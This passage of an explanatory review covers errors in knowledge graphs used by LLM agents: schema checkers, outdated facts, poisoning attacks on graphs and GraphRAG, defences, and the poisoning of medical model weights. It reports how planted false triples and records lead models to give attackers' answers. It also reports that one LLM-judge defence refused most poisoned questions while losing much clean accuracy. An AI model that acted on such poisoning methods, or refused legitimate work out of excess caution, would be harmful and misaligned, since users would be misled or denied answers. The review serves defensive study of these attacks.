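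Most of the curated schemas' false alarms came from relations that the data used but the schema didn't declare. Some rules also contradicted the data. UniProt's ontology requires decimal numbers for a property called "maximum", but all 139 of the property's values are whole numbers. A data-derived schema largely avoids such clashes because its rules are derived from patterns in the data. For the same reason, it would accept a mistake that occurs often enough in the graph.

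The curated schemas did worse elsewhere. The table shows the share of correct answers they flagged, for the six models that had enough correct answers to compare.

| Graph | Correct answers flagged by the curated schema |
|---|---|
| UniProt | 15–19% |
| Rhea (biochemical reactions) | 23–63% |
| A company's graph | 21–26% |
| A private graph with nearly a billion triples | 56–73% |

On the private graph, most of the data used different identifiers from the ontology. An expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, and false alarms then rose to 70–85%. The data-derived schema flagged few correct answers on any of these graphs. The researchers also replaced all the names in a copy of Rhea with meaningless codes. On that copy, the curated schema flagged 57% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's correct answers, while the data-derived schema flagged none of its answers, correct or wrong.

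On UniProt, agents that retried after a flag from the curated schema fixed 28 wrong answers and spoiled 5 correct ones, so false alarms did less damage than one might expect. Much of the benefit may have come from trying again, because a plain request to re-check led to about the same accuracy as a message naming the broken rule. A retry after a curated flag used a median of about 66,000 tokens. The judge's flags were right more often, but agents that acted on them fixed 40 answers and spoiled 83.

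Results may depend on the questions. On a separate set of UniProt questions written by people, Sonnet got only 12% right, and the curated schema's flags beat random ones by 8.7 points. On similar questions about Rhea, the flags did no better than chance. Orzechowski and colleagues also put the schemas in the agents' prompts as background. Accuracy on UniProt was 2.1 points higher with the data-derived schema than with the curated one, but the data-derived schema had no consistent advantage on Rhea.

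### When the graph itself is wrong

Suppose the graph contains (Boris, born in, Lyon) and (Lyon, country, France), although Boris was actually born in Ghent. The graph then supports the false answer that he was born in France. If a model correctly writes "Belgium", a checker like KGR will prompt it to change its answer. No rule about types will catch the error, because Lyon is a valid birthplace.

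Outdated entries have the same effect. A checker that used the old copy of Freebase in which Ollanta Humala is still Peru's president would wrongly correct a model that named a later president. Dolci and colleagues warn that even Wikidata can be out of date, though they don't measure how often.

A fact in a graph can also be too new to apply. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a system that builds a graph from official guidance on British building regulations. On each of two large document collections, the system answered questions about five rules that hadn't yet taken effect and presented one of them as current. It had found the right document but left the starting date out of its answer. Five questions are very few, but the error has a plausible cause, since the text and graph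 descriptions the system used didn't record which edition they came from.

Graphs built from documents add extraction errors, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that altering less than 0.05% of the source text cut a GraphRAG system's accuracy from 95% to 50%. The edits were chosen to do damage, so they don't show how much harm ordinary typing errors would cause.

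### Random errors and deliberate ones

Sui and colleagues found that models coped with a lot of random damage to a graph. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, compared random false triples with ones designed to lead to a particular wrong answer. For each question, they added as many as 20 false triples to graphs from Freebase and left the true triples in place. The table shows F1 on WebQSP.

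| System | No false triples | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| G-Retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |

Random triples did little harm, even to RoG, the system most harmed by the targeted ones. GCR was less affected, although its guarantee that every path exists in the graph does not protect against false paths in the graph itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that having a separate general model choose the final answer helped.

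In tests of RoG and SubgraphRAG, the retriever picked up at least one false triple for more than 90% of the questions, but the answering model didn't always use it. With SubgraphRAG on CWQ, the model's output included the false answer in only about half of the cases where it had been retrieved. The models may have rejected some false triples that contradicted facts they had learned in training.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to false triples. This holds in absolute terms, since RoG's F1 fell by 24 points with GPT-4 as the answering model and by 18 with Llama 2. But Llama 2 started much lower, so its relative loss was slightly larger, at 44% compared with 39% for GPT-4.

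*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents querying a graph of program code. The graph recorded a security safeguard that the code did not have. When asked directly whether the code was protected, the models accepted the false record in all 269 valid trials. When given an open-ended request to analyse the code's security, the three models tested this way accepted it 3% to 55% of the time.

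The false record had to look plausible to be accepted, and three models rejected a crude version every time. GPT-5.1 always accepted the record when a query returned it, but never when it was pasted into the prompt as text. This behaviour is to be expected when a system tells a model to trust its graph, because the model had no other source to compare with the record.

Someone without access to a graph can still corrupt it by planting a false fact in the documents it is built from. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *GraphRAG under Fire* that an attack designed for ordinary text retrieval succeeded on 88.4% of MuSiQue questions when the system used plain retrieval, compared with 57.6% when it used Microsoft's GraphRAG. One reason they give is that the model extracting the triples often processes the true and false statements together and keeps the more consistent one. Attacks designed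 for graphs succeeded up to 98% of the time.

Yingyan He got a different result on the building regulations. Poisoned text produced the attacker's answer for 33 of 150 questions, and an attack aimed at the graph did so for 22. Answers that also included the correct value didn't count as successes, which may explain part of the gap.

### Which defences work?

The simplest defence is to limit who can change the graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that many agents only need to read a graph but connect with an account that can also write to it. Read-only access stops changes through those accounts, but not errors that enter through the documents or from an authorised editor.

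Source tracking can remove untrusted material before it reaches the model. Yingyan He gave the building-regulations system a list of approved documents and filtered out passages from any others. On 72 poisoned questions, this raised accuracy from about 42% to 86%, with no measurable loss on the clean index. The filter checks a passage's source, not its truth, so it would also exclude a genuine new amendment until someone approved it.

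The filter also missed some text in the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which were merged from several documents with no record of where each part came from. False claims still reached the model through these descriptions, and so did the wording of a genuine amendment that nobody had put on the list. A company that relies on source tracking therefore has to vet documents before it builds the graph and record the source of each triple and description.

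Two other defences in the same thesis did badly. One compared relations in the graph with a table of approved values and had no measurable effect, partly because the table covered only 77 of the 150 questions. The other used a language model to check whether the cited passages supported each answer. With this check on, the system refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and its accuracy on clean ones fell by 58 to 74 percentage points. With all three defences on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 20% of the poisoned questions.

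Cross-checking against an independent source looks more promising. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool that searched the program code, which didn't contain the safeguard. Two models never simply accepted the graph's false record, and the third accepted it in two of eight valid trials. In most answers, the models pointed out the contradiction or rejected the record. Each model had at most ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The method also needs a second source without the same error.

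Stronger warnings in the system prompt telling models to be sceptical had no effect. When asked to reconsider whether any of their evidence might be unreliable, models expressed doubt about true records exactly as often as false ones. A follow-up question naming the suspicious record worked much better, but whoever asks it must already suspect the record.

Another approach, described in *GuardRAG* (2026), is to group similar retrieved documents and remove the groups that look coordinated. This filter made poisoning attacks on text retrieval less successful, but it works poorly when only a few poisoned documents are retrieved, and it can flag legitimate sources as an attack because they agree. The second problem would probably be worse with graphs, because many true triples about the same entity look alike.

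### The same errors in a model's weights

Training a model on a false triple does similar harm. Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to spread medical errors. The damage is hard to notice because corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, as *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts more directly, by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. The model repeated the false facts but performed as before on other biomedical tasks.

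Errors that a model learned in training are harder to remove than a false triple in a graph. An editor can delete (Boris, born in, Lyon) from the graph, and a query log can show which earlier answers relied on it. In a graph built from documents, someone may also have to rebuild the descriptions and summaries that repeat the error. A trained model has no such entry to delete. According to the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), training loses the link between an output and its sources unless developers preserve it.

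Editing the weights often leaves related answers unchanged, as the tests with Prince's sibling showed. Retraining on corrected data is more thorough, but someone first has to find the false statement in the training text. Screening the output against a graph, as Alber and colleagues did, can stop some errors from reaching users, but the errors stay in the model and can reappear wherever its output isn't screened.
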